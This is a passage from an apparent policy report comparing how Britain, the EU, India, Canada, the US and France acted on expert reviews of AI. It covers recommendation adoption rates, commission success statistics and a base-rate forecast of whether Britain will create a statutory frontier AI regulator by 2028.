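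Lawyers were unconvinced. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by the owners, he said, but that is different from a ban. The law also covers only training that takes place in Britain. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London over the copying of its photographs, but dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A model trained in California can be sold in London even if the training would have been unlawful in Britain. Clifford had also recommended loosening this law, and the government was still considering the proposal, which would have removed the protection Narayan was relying on.

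The government announced its own measures on 12 October. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the moment with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors. Narayan argued that earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so expert institutions matter as much as statutes. That is a fair reading of the history, but the inspectors of 1833 got their powers, including the right to enter a mill, from an Act of Parliament, whereas the AI Security Institute tests the models that companies let it test.

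The package was mostly a list of things to look into. One firm commitment, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was to extend two pilots that had used AI to find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. Ministers would also "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported, and, in the coming months, set out support for AI verification, the checking of developers' claims about their systems.

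The cyber bill was already before Parliament, so it could carry an AI clause, much as the American defence bill does. As drafted, though, it regulates likely victims of an attack, namely data centres, IT contractors and essential services such as hospitals and water companies, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would cover AI developers only if ministers added an amendment.

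The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, without a new bill. By mid-October they had not used this power, according to Rough.

### Ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to answer them the same day (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The MPs published their findings 36 days after the hearing. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

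The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) begins with the weaknesses of the voluntary system. The MPs wrote that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when its assessment differs from a company's. They identified ten gaps, and the table lists each with the closest thing ministers had offered by early December.

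| Gap identified by the MPs | Closest government step, October to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | The AI Security Institute to publish details of proposed international standards |
| No legal power to get access to models | An offer to companies of the institute's help with evaluation |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A principle for international talks; details of support for verification to follow |
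| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | A principle that people must be able to step in |
| No safety evidence required before release | Compulsory independent testing rejected |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Possible reporting rules through the cyber regime |
| No power to restrict or stop deployment | An appeal to companies not to release what they cannot control |
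| Too few safeguards for releases that cannot be undone | A principle of keeping AI from bad actors |
| Poor liability and redress | None |
| Poor protection for whistleblowers | None |

Incident reporting is the only item that could be added to an existing bill. The other middle rows contain principles, offers and appeals, none of which binds a developer. Canada's dead bill would have partly filled at least three of the ten gaps, with its incident reports, audits and power to order a system withdrawn.

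The MPs thought that filling the gaps one by one would not be enough, so they suggested combining five approaches: targeted rules, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The general duty is the most interesting of these for a fast-changing technology because Parliament does not have to guess the next danger. It is also the hardest for a company to know it has met. The committee asked the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

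A formal reply is due about two months after publication, so around 18 January 2027. The nearest thing to a reply so far is an exchange on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read from a letter by the AI Security Institute, which believed, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham then offered four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. Burnham suggested that the verifiers might even work inside the labs.

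Byrne welcomed these as an echo of the committee's report. Burnham instead credited the AI Security Institute, other leaders and the labs themselves, some of which had said that intervention was needed. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the MPs changed anything, although twelve days after a report is very early to look for an effect.

Burnham planned to take the principles abroad. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and the prime minister will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The bill he promised to pass was the cyber one, and Khan (2026) wrote the next day in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "Principles are not laws."

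In a BBC interview on 6 December, reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called for developers to let independent researchers examine models before release, just as aircraft and drug makers undergo safety assessments. For more than two years no minister had openly refused any part of the promise.

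### India relies on the laws it has

India has come close to requiring advance approval of AI models once, for two weeks in March 2024. On 1 March the electronics ministry issued an advisory asking platforms to get government permission before offering Indian users under-tested or unreliable models. Start-up founders protested, lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to impose the requirement, and a new advisory on 15 March dropped it.

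In January 2025, a subcommittee working under the Indian government's principal scientific adviser published draft recommendations for comment. It proposed a single committee to coordinate ministries, a technical secretariat to advise them, a database of AI incidents, and voluntary industry commitments on transparency. Most of its proposals were addressed to officials. It expected existing law, if enforced, to deal with most harms.

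That November the ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which are not binding on companies. A second committee, led by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at this stage because laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already applied. The committee recommended amending those laws where gaps appeared, and it gave roles to a governance group drawn from ministries and to the AI Safety Institute.

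The ministry did write binding rules within three months, under a statute from 2000. In February 2026 it amended the rules for online platforms, requiring them to label AI-generated audio and video and to take down unlawful material within three hours of an order, a shorter deadline than before. This is the strongest evidence for the committee's view, since a ministry that already has the power can act much faster than a parliament. But a law about platforms covers what users see, and it doesn't apply to a company that trains a dangerous model and never posts anything. Britain's unused power to make AI regulations was also aimed mainly at illegal content.

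### How the EU's advice became law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. In April 2019 the group published voluntary ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that the final text no longer included the term "red lines". A second report, in June 2019, recommended a risk-based approach to regulation and a ban on mass scoring of citizens. The group finished its work in July 2020 with a self-assessment checklist.

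On paper, the EU group's ethics guidelines look no stronger than India's, but the Commission followed them with a bill. In July 2019, before taking office as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days. The Commission published only a white paper in that time, in February 2020, and proposed the bill in April 2021. That was over a year late, in line with the Canadian and British record, but the bill turned several of the group's requirements (data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness) into legal duties for companies that sell high-risk systems. The AI Act also bans social scoring. It came into force in August 2024, a little over five years after the ethics guidelines.

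Member states and the European Parliament added the EU's most important rules for advanced AI to the Commission's 2021 draft, which had nothing specific on general-purpose models. The Parliament pushed hard for them after ChatGPT appeared. The final text requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Those duties took effect for new models in August 2025, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The expert group deserves little of the credit for these rules, though its advice had led to the bill that legislators amended to include them.

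In November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, partly to protect young companies such as the Paris developer Mistral. EU governments vote on laws by qualified majority, so France could not have stopped the AI Act alone. Because the Act is a regulation, it applies to Mistral without a French statute. Neither Villani's report nor the AI Commission's created a French legal duty for developers. The binding rules came from the EU, which neither report advised.

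Two things seem to have made the difference in the EU. The expert group advised the European Commission, which is normally the only body that can propose EU legislation, so its advice did not have to pass from one institution to another. The Commission's president had also publicly committed to a law while the group was still working. British select committees have neither advantage. Byrne's committee can publish reports, summon witnesses and embarrass the government, but ministers control most of the Commons' time and introduce almost every bill that passes.

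The explanation is incomplete, because Britain's Labour government had the power to pass the law, having won a large majority in 2024 on a manifesto that promised it. But it never published a draft. Once a draft exists, opponents have to argue for amending it, and it remains when the officials who worked on it move on. Canada did have a draft, Bill C-27, but it died when Parliament was prorogued, whereas EU proposals can continue after a European election. The EU is also only one success, which is weak evidence for a general theory. Its size probably helped, since few developers will give up some 450 million consumers to avoid paperwork.

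### The case for voluntary rules

Reynolds's argument centres on Britain's size. The leading models come from the US and China, so a British testing law could not slow their development, and developers might respond by keeping their models out of Britain. The country would then face AI-enabled attacks without the best defensive tools. The worry is plausible. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in July that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most advanced systems. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty, even though the EU market is several times larger than Britain's. Byrne's committee accepted that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

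There is also a sensible argument for waiting. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a debate over whether to create a frontier AI regulator soon or leave it to a later bill, because safety standards and the science behind them are immature. A legal test that measures the wrong thing can be worse than none, since a company that passes it can cite the result as evidence of safety. A government witness similarly told a parliamentary committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit the technology's direction (UK Parliament). C-27 gives this some support, because its drafters wrote it before ChatGPT and the minister had to propose new duties for general-purpose systems seventeen months later.

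Cooperation has also let the UK's AI Security Institute evaluate new models from the leading developers. In October, it was testing the latest generation after working with the developers and the US government. The institute began in 2023 and has done this without a statute, while Canada's AIDA was stuck in committee. Companies may also tell a cooperative expert body things they would show a regulator only through lawyers.

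Voluntary access is weakest when interests diverge. On 30 November Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's study of the company. Anthropic had let the evaluator in voluntarily and decided what the public could read. Resources are also unequal. Metreweli put annual world spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, about 25,000 times the £80 million she gave for the institute's funding.

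The government's solution to the access problem is international agreement, because a company cannot avoid a rule that applies everywhere. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) backs using the G20 presidency for this but points out that Britain needs the US and China on board. The US administration has spent a year trying to strike down state AI laws, so it is not an obvious partner in binding rules, though Burnham could cite President Trump's use of the word "guardrails" in support. If the compact is voluntary, it will only extend the existing arrangement to more countries.

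Ministers have also used the access argument to support more than it can. It is a strong argument against requiring a licence or test before release, because a developer can avoid that burden by skipping Britain. It is much weaker against requiring developers to report incidents that have already happened, or legally protecting employees who speak up, because these measures place little burden on developers. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, has its headquarters in London, and its staff there work under British employment law. Reynolds refused compulsory testing but left incident reporting and employee protection open, so ministers could still accept both in their January reply without contradicting that position.

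## Which recommendations took effect: a comparison across reviews

Comparing similar recommendations across the five countries helps show why proposals for funding have fared better than proposals for legal rules. Counts of what happened to other commissions' recommendations also show how AI reviews compare with reviews on other subjects.

### Twenty recommendations side by side

The table has four recommendations from each country: one for computing power, one for a public body or programme, one for people, research or data, and one for a legal rule. Where reviewers made several proposals of the same kind, the table uses the one with the best-documented outcome. This favours proposals that somebody acted on over those that were quietly dropped, so the table probably overstates the success rate.

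High cost means more than about $50 million of public money. "Bodies" counts the ministries and agencies that had to act, apart from the finance ministry. "Law" shows whether the proposal called for a legal rule or needed one to work. "Companies" shows whether the proposal offered companies money, customers or data, or gave them duties.

| Country | Recommendation | Cost | Bodies | Law | Companies | Took effect by late 2026? |
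|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | National research computing resource (2020) | High | 3+ | No | Gain | Partly: a pilot |
| US | White House technology council (2020) | Low | 3+ | No | Neither | No: lapsed |
| US | Coding tests and skill pay for defence staff (2020) | Low | 1–2 | Yes | Neither | Yes: binding on the Pentagon |
| US | Risk assessments of AI at security agencies (2021) | Low | 3+ | Yes | Neither | Partly: agencies must list AI uses |
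| UK | Exascale supercomputer (2023) | High | 1–2 | No | Gain | Yes: funded again after a reversal, size undecided |
| UK | AI Council (2017) | Low | 1–2 | No | Neither | No: closed in 2023 |
| UK | AI scholarship (2025) | Low | 1–2 | No | Neither | Yes: funded |
| UK | Looser copyright law for AI training (2025) | Low | 1–2 | Yes | Some gain, some lose | No: undecided |
| France | Supercomputer for AI research (2018) | High | 1–2 | No | Gain | Yes: funded |
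| France | Network of AI institutes (2018) | High | 1–2 | No | Neither | Yes: funded |
| France | Three times as many people trained in AI (2018) | High | 1–2 | No | Neither | No: lapsed |
| France | Easier access to health data (2024) | Low | 1–2 | Yes | Gain | No: old procedure kept |
| Canada | Domestic computing facilities (2025) | High | 1–2 | No | Gain | Yes: funded, largely with earlier money |
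| Canada | Wider remit for the AI Safety Institute (2025) | Low | 1–2 | No | Neither | Partly: more money for testing |
| Canada | National AI literacy strategy (2025) | Low | 1–2 | No | Neither | Yes: funded |
| Canada | Risk tiers and red lines for AI systems (2025) | Low | 1–2 | Yes | Duties | No: not adopted |
| India | Cloud computing platform (2018) | High | 1–2 | No | Gain | Yes: funded from 2024, through private suppliers |
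| India | National AI mission (2018) | High | 3+ | No | Gain | Yes: funded from 2024 |
| India | Data banks and exchanges (2018) | Low | 1–2 | No | Gain | Yes: funded from 2024 |
| India | Amendments to existing laws to cover AI (2025) | Low | 3+ | Yes | Duties | Partly: labelling rules bind online platforms |

Ten of the 20 took effect, four did so partly and six did not. The next table sorts them by feature.

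| Feature | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a legal rule | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Needed no legal rule | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| High cost | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Low cost | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| One or two bodies | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Three or more bodies | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Companies gained | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Companies unaffected, or some gained and some lost | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Companies bore duties | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whether a proposal took effect was more closely related to whether it needed a legal rule than to its cost. Nine of the 14 proposals that needed no legal rule took effect, compared with one of the six that needed one, and that rule binds the Pentagon rather than companies. Expensive proposals took effect more often than cheap ones, but the cheap group includes all six proposals for legal rules. Three of the other six cheap proposals took effect.

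A small, hand-picked sample can suggest a pattern but cannot prove one. If calling for legal rules made no difference, and ten of the 20 proposals succeeded at random, the six legal ones would still have one success or none about 7% of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence because it assumes 20 independent cases. India's three funded proposals all depended on one cabinet decision in March 2024, and counting them as one leaves eight successes out of 18. Canada's funding is only months old and could still lapse. Another reader could also reasonably classify three or four of the proposals differently.

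### How often other commissions succeed

The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission is the closest match for the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI). Congress created both in the same defence act, both drafted legal text, and James Langevin promoted both sets of proposals.

The Solarium commissioners made 82 recommendations in March 2020, and a successor project has checked them every year since. By September 2022 it counted 25, or 30.5%, as fully implemented. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) shows that the share reached 47.6% in 2024 and fell to 35.4% in 2025, a net loss of ten recommendations in a year. For example, the director of national intelligence announced the closure of a centre for cyber threat intelligence that the Biden administration had re-established. The post of national cyber director, which Congress wrote into law, still exists.

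Mark Montgomery was the commission's executive director, so its own people do this counting. They had a reason to make the record look good, though they also published the fall, which supports their case for restoring budgets. They count a recommendation as implemented if it led to a law, an executive order or other definitive action, whether or not that action achieved anything. *Recipe for Success* (2025), from FDD, the think tank that houses the project, claims that three-quarters of the recommendations "have been implemented". But Ma and Montgomery's own breakdown that month, which covers 116 recommendations including those from later papers, lists 42 as implemented and 37 as nearly implemented, or 68% together.

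Some of the recommendations that took effect were also minor. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) listed 27 provisions of the fiscal 2021 defence act that drew on its work. One created the post of national cyber director, which changed how the White House is organised. Eleven only ordered a study, review or report, and another extended the commission's term.

The Future of Defense Task Force (2022), a group of House Armed Services Committee members, borrowed the Solarium method to score its own 55 recommendations 18 months after making them. Its two chairs, Seth Moulton and Jim Banks, reported that 14 were fully or nearly implemented, 34 were partly implemented or started, and seven had stalled. The large middle group is hard to interpret because "started" required only a significant effort to begin writing a recommendation into law or policy. The recommendations included a global treaty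 on AI, which would need other countries' agreement.

Academics have used larger samples. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart traced 340 proposals for reforming US intelligence from 12 studies, published between 1991 and 2001 by six national commissions, three think tanks and three government bodies. Zegart checked whether officials had carried out each proposal before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and found no action at all on 268 of them (79%). Zegart writes in the book that several of the 35 successful proposals merely called for more study, and in the blog post *9/11* (2007) that most of them did.

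Jordan Tama, another political scientist, studied all 51 US commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. Tama checked whether the government had adopted each panel's main proposals, at least in part, within two years (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*). Tama also asked participants and officials to rate each panel's impact from one to five. The median was 2.95, and the commission on the 2001 attacks scored highest, at 4.61.

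In Britain, *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a paper for the Institute for Government, relies on a count by the Thirlwall Inquiry, which looked at 29 earlier inquiries. Such inquiries usually follow a disaster or scandal, so their recommendations are rarely about a new technology. The institute's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* found that select committees had given dedicated follow-up to only six of 68 inquiries since 1990. That figure does not show how many recommendations took effect, because a government can carry out recommendations that no committee checks.

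Canada has no comparable rate. *Commissions of Inquiry and Policy Change* (2014), edited by Inwood and Johns, contains case studies of ten landmark inquiries. The case studies are useful for studying how inquiries change policy, but they cannot provide a typical success rate because the inquiries were chosen for their importance.

| Reviews | Who counted | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
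| US cyber commission, 82 recommendations | Ma and Montgomery, its successor project | Law, order or other definitive action | 30.5% in 2022, 35.4% in 2025 |
| US House defence task force, 55 recommendations | Its own chairs | Fully or nearly written into law or policy | 25% |
| 12 US studies, 340 intelligence recommendations | Zegart | Full implementation before September 2001 | 10% |
| 51 US national security commissions | Tama, as FDD reports the rates | Main proposals adopted within two years | About 50% after a crisis, 31% otherwise |
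| 29 UK public inquiries, over 1,400 recommendations | Thirlwall Inquiry | Adopted | Under 22% |

By strict counts, 10% to about 35% of recommendations took effect, except for commissions that followed a crisis. The rate was higher for the 20 AI recommendations, at 50%, mainly because of how they were chosen for the table. The British AI action plan scored 76%, above the range, and the American plan scored 7%, below it.

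Small differences in definition can also make a commission look exceptional. FDD compares the 58% of Solarium recommendations that were implemented or partly implemented within about two years with the 31% that were "fully adopted" from commissions without a crisis. Counting only full implementation, the Solarium figure is 30.5%, so the commission was typical on that measure.

### Five explanations

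Of the factors that might help recommendations take effect, a crisis has the best statistical support. Tama found evidence that commissions do better after a crisis, with a narrow mandate, and when the executive creates them. Crises also explain much of the difference between Tama and Zegart, who agree on more than their headline findings suggest. Zegart used a stricter standard and studied a decade in which no crisis forced the intelligence agencies to change.

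A crisis can even revive an old report. In January 2001 a commission led by Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of an attack on American soil, but the press and the new president largely ignored the warning. After the September attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman called both chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 (Tama, 2011, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*).

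But a crisis alone is not enough for recommendations to take effect. President Johnson set up the Kerner Commission after the Detroit riots of 1967, and its report sold more than two million copies but did not change policy significantly. In AI, ChatGPT's release probably helped India's mission and certainly redirected French spending, but the incidents of summer 2026 had produced principles and no new British statute by early December.

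**Ready legal text and a sponsor in power** are hard to separate as causes. The Solarium staff turned 54 of their 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft law, and the NSCAI did much the same. The House AI task force of 2024 supplied no draft clauses and got far less enacted. But the two successful commissions also had the same sponsor, Langevin, and used the same bill in the same year, so they are closer to one case than two. FDD reports that the pandemic also helped, because it disrupted lobbying in 2020 and legislators looking for material for the defence bill had Solarium's text readily available.

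Two cases suggest that a proposed legal rule needs both legal text and enough political support to take effect. Canada's AI bill lacked the support, and Labour's promised British bill had a majority behind it but no text.

Tama said that a commission needs a champion inside government, but that the champion may appear only after the report, as Lieberman did. This makes the explanation hard to refute, because whoever gets a proposal through will look like its champion afterwards. The explanation is more useful before the outcome is known, when an observer can check whether a named legislator chairs the right committee.

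The AI sample doesn't support the idea that recommendations are more likely to take effect if they cost less money. The number of organisations that have to change seems to matter more, since only one of the five proposals that needed action from three or more fully took effect. In a roundtable on Tama's book, the political scientist Glenn Hastedt suggested sorting recommendations into budgetary, personnel and organisational ones, and expected the last to be hardest to carry out. Zegart's count of 340 intelligence proposals fits that expectation. Of these, 94 asked agencies to coordinate better with one another or with the rest of government, and almost none of those succeeded.

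**Industry support.** Six of the eight proposals that offered companies something took effect. All six needed only money, so the table cannot show whether they succeeded because companies supported them or because they needed no new legal rule. The two proposals to help AI developers by changing the law, on health data and British copyright, stalled. Publishers and artists also opposed copyright reform, because they would lose what developers gained. Support from companies probably matters most when no other organised group stands to lose.

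### Would governments have done it anyway?

The strongest objection to all these counts is that governments commission reviews of what they already intend to do. A minister who has decided to build a supercomputer can appoint experts who already support building one, then accept their advice. The recommendation then counts as adopted although it changed nothing.

There is good evidence that governments use reviews to advance policies they already favour. In 1983 President Reagan used a panel led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to win support in Congress for a disputed nuclear missile. That year the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, sponsored a commission on the bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut to advance reforms he already wanted. Canada's Macdonald Commission recommended free trade with the US although nearly every witness from outside business opposed it.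 In *When They Jacked The Old Age Pension*, a review of Inwood and Johns's book, Doan writes that "the game was set".

Four of the ten AI recommendations that took effect seem to have had government support before the reviews reported. Canadian ministers had promised money for computing before they appointed their task force, and British ministers had committed to an exascale computer in 2018, five years before the review. Macron announced a national strategy and its budget the day after Villani reported, so officials had probably largely decided on the French institutes and supercomputer beforehand.

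Governments may also want a review for its own sake. Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, ran four survey experiments on how Americans react when a president hands an issue to a commission. They concluded that presidents can use commissions to look active without a public backlash. Their results also cast doubt on whether the public finds commissions especially credible, and credibility is the source of influence Tama stresses. Tama's argument could still hold for legislators, who may care more than voters about a unanimous bipartisan report.

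The objection that governments commission only the advice they want can't fully explain the record, because such governments would carry out far more than 10% to 35% of it. Presidents also lose control of their panels. The Kerner Commission blamed white institutions for the conditions in black neighbourhoods and embarrassed Johnson by implying that his social programmes were failing. It is harder to answer the objection that ministers, even if they can't control what reviewers write, can pick the recommendations they already favoured and let the rest lapse.

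Researchers have tried several ways to tell whether reviews cause the reforms that follow them. Tama used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. This can show which commissions do best, but the data include no crises without a commission, so they can't show how much a government would have reformed anyway.

A second method is to interview people involved in the reviews. Tama interviewed 209, including officials responsible for the subjects under review, who could know of changes that outsiders missed. But people who served on a panel have reason to rate it highly, and the number of interviews per commission ranged from two to 20. Loch Johnson, a scholar who had worked for the Aspin-Brown commission on intelligence, pointed out that it scored 2.78, below the 3.08 of a terrorism commission whose main proposals the government had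 not adopted a year and a half later. Johnson was defending a former employer, but his comparison shows that a commission's rating may not match its adoption record.

Tracing a single proposal gives more convincing evidence, especially if those in power had opposed it. President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first resisted the 9/11 Commission's plan for a director of national intelligence, but Congress created the post in 2004. The idea dated back at least to a 1971 report. Tama accepts that most commission proposals are recycled, but argues that endorsement by a respected panel can give an old idea the support it lacked. Congress gave the director less power than the commission wanted, which is also consistent with opponents accepting the reform under pressure.

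Few AI recommendations pass such a demanding test. The recommendation for coding tests for defence staff may come closest, because Congress put the commission's wording into law within a year and no earlier government commitment is apparent. But the matching wording shows only where the text came from, and legislators may already have wanted something similar. Most of the larger AI recommendations that took effect had supporters in government before the reviews began.

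Defenders of commissions reply that adoption is too narrow a measure because reviews also change what governments discuss and who works for them. The Hart-Rudman commission put a homeland security agency on the agenda before anyone in power wanted one. Bush rejected the gradual withdrawal that the Iraq Study Group proposed in 2006, but senior campaign officials told Tama that Barack Obama had deliberately based a plan for ending the war on the group's report. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the Pentagon steering committee that Congress required years after the NSCAI proposed one.

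The other way recommendations take effect is through the careers of the people who worked on the reviews. Chris Inglis, a Solarium commissioner, became the first national cyber director, a post the commission had proposed. Wendy Hall, as a member of the AI Council, and Anne Bouverot, as Macron's summit envoy, held similar positions. Such people can keep arguing for a proposal long after the review has closed, and they know the reasons for it.

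These effects are real but easy to exaggerate. Inglis, Hall and Bouverot were prominent before their reviews, which is why ministers and legislators chose them. Given enough years, a defender of a review can also find some later policy that resembles almost any recommendation. The case for a review's influence is strongest when a decision-maker visibly used the report, as Lieberman did when he called its authors to testify and wrote their proposal into a bill. For the Pentagon committee, the only evidence so far is that later policy resembles its recommendations.

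## Forecasting policy responses to advanced AI from this record

Forecasters can use past adoption rates as a starting estimate of how likely a government is to act on a proposal about AI. For the US in 2026, a forecaster using this record would have expected executive orders and voluntary deals but no new statute, and that is mostly what happened. The record would not have led them to expect the Commerce Department to force an AI company to withdraw its two most powerful models within hours.

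### From a count to a probability

A forecast needs an event that two people who disagree could both check on a set date. "Britain will regulate AI" is too vague, because a data protection rule from 2018 already regulates some AI, and readers might disagree about whether a new guidance note counts. Once the event is defined, the forecaster chooses a reference class (comparable past cases), takes the base rate (how often the event happened in them) and only then adjusts for the present case, because people who start with the present case can nearly always find reasons why it is special.

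With few cases, a raw percentage is misleading. If none of four comparable bills passed, the raw rate is 0%, but that doesn't make it certain that a fifth will fail. A common correction is (s+1)/(n+2), where s is the number of successes in n cases. It assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely. In this example, it gives the fifth bill a 1/6 chance of passing, or about 17%.

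The small-sample correction can be applied to the promises governments made after reviews. Ministers in Britain, France and Canada set four dates for a strategy or roadmap and missed all four, so the estimated chance of meeting the next such date is also 17%. Two of the four dates were for the same Canadian strategy, and counting them as one raises the estimate to 20%.

The correction makes little difference for larger samples. Of the Solarium cyber commission's 82 recommendations, 25 were implemented (in 2022), and of the House defence task force's 55, 14 were. Together that is 39 of 137, or 28%, which the correction raises to 29%.

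The definition of success matters much more. If partial implementation counts, the Solarium count rises to about 48 and the task force count to 48, for a pooled rate of about 70%. Adding Amy Zegart's count of US intelligence proposals, in which 35 of 340 succeeded on a strict test, lowers the original 28% to 16%. A forecaster could defend any of these rates as "the base rate". Recommendations in the same report also share a sponsor and a political moment, so for some purposes the 137 recommendations from two reviews are closer to two independent cases.

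A forecaster can also split the question into steps:

P(effect) = P(accepted) × P(instrument found, given accepted) × P(survives, given instrument)

The instrument is the statute, order or budget line that puts a recommendation into force. The British government agreed to 47 of Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations, which the formula turns into 92%. Of the eight recommendations scored earlier by output, five were complete, which gives 60%. The best available figure for survival comes from the US, where the number of Solarium recommendations in force fell from 39 to 29 in the first year of a new presidency, which gives 73%. Multiplying these rough figures gives about 40%.

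That 40% is unreliable because it mixes two countries and uses a sample that makes the British government look better than it is. Splitting the estimate into steps is still useful because it shows which step deserves attention. British ministers accept nearly every proposal, so news that they have accepted one should hardly change a forecast, while news that a bill has a draft and a date should change it a lot.

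### A worked example: a British frontier AI regulator by the end of 2028

One question to forecast is whether the UK will have a statutory regulator for frontier AI by 31 December 2028. The answer would be yes only if, by then, an Act of Parliament has received royal assent and gives a named public body the power to demand access to the most capable general-purpose models or to stop their release. Putting the AI Security Institute into law without such powers would not count, and neither would amending the cyber security bill now before Parliament to require incident reporting. Amending an existing bill is the easiest step for ministers, so counting it would make a yes much more likely.

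The closest reference class is the four earlier attempts by these countries' own governments to put duties on AI developers. Canada's bill died, Britain's Labour government never published its draft, President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting duty, and India withdrew its approval requirement after two weeks. With no successes in four cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a new attempt a 17% chance of success. Counting the EU's AI Act as a fifth case, and a success, raises that to 29%. The EU belongs in the class because its law binds developers, but leaving it out is also reasonable because its legislative process is very different from Britain's.

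Several facts suggest a lower estimate for Britain. The business secretary has rejected compulsory testing, the department that promised the bill no longer exists, and a general election must take place by August 2029, which leaves at most two parliamentary sessions. Other facts suggest a higher estimate. The prime minister has promised to chair a cabinet committee on AI, a committee of MPs has set out the gaps, and the government has a large enough majority to pass its bills. The next table gives judgements on each step.

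| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers commit to a regulator with these powers | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| The Act passes by the end of 2028, given that commitment | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| The Act is still in force on 31 December 2028 | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| All three | 6% | 14% | 27% |

This gives a range of 6% to 27%, with 14% in the middle, a little below the base rate. The calculation illustrates the method, and its inputs are guesses that another person could reasonably change. The second row is probably the most important. Labour had already made a commitment in its 2024 manifesto, and more than two years later there was no draft, so a new promise alone would justify only a modest increase in the estimate, while a published bill would justify a large one.

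### What the US did when stronger models arrived

The method can also be checked against a year in which AI changed quickly. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, with a small group of organisations so that they could patch their systems first. AEI, a Washington think tank, said the administration was caught "flat-footed". Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called for developers to have to prove a model safe before release, as drug makers must with new drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, walked that back the same evening.

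The table lists the main federal steps that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Nobody; voluntary |
| 2 June | Executive order on advanced AI and security | Agencies |
| 5 June | Presidential memorandum on AI in national security | Agencies; suppliers through their contracts |
| 12 June | Export control on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
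| 30 June | Export control withdrawn | – |
| August | Framework for testing frontier models finished | Nobody; voluntary |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Nobody; voluntary |
| 3 December | First deadlines under the accord | Nobody; voluntary |

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the president on 21 May to object to the order, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, according to Fortune (2026). Trump dropped the signing, then signed an order 12 days later, in June. The lobbying does not seem to have changed the order's central point, because Tech Policy Press reports that the May draft and the final text both ruled out mandatory licensing.

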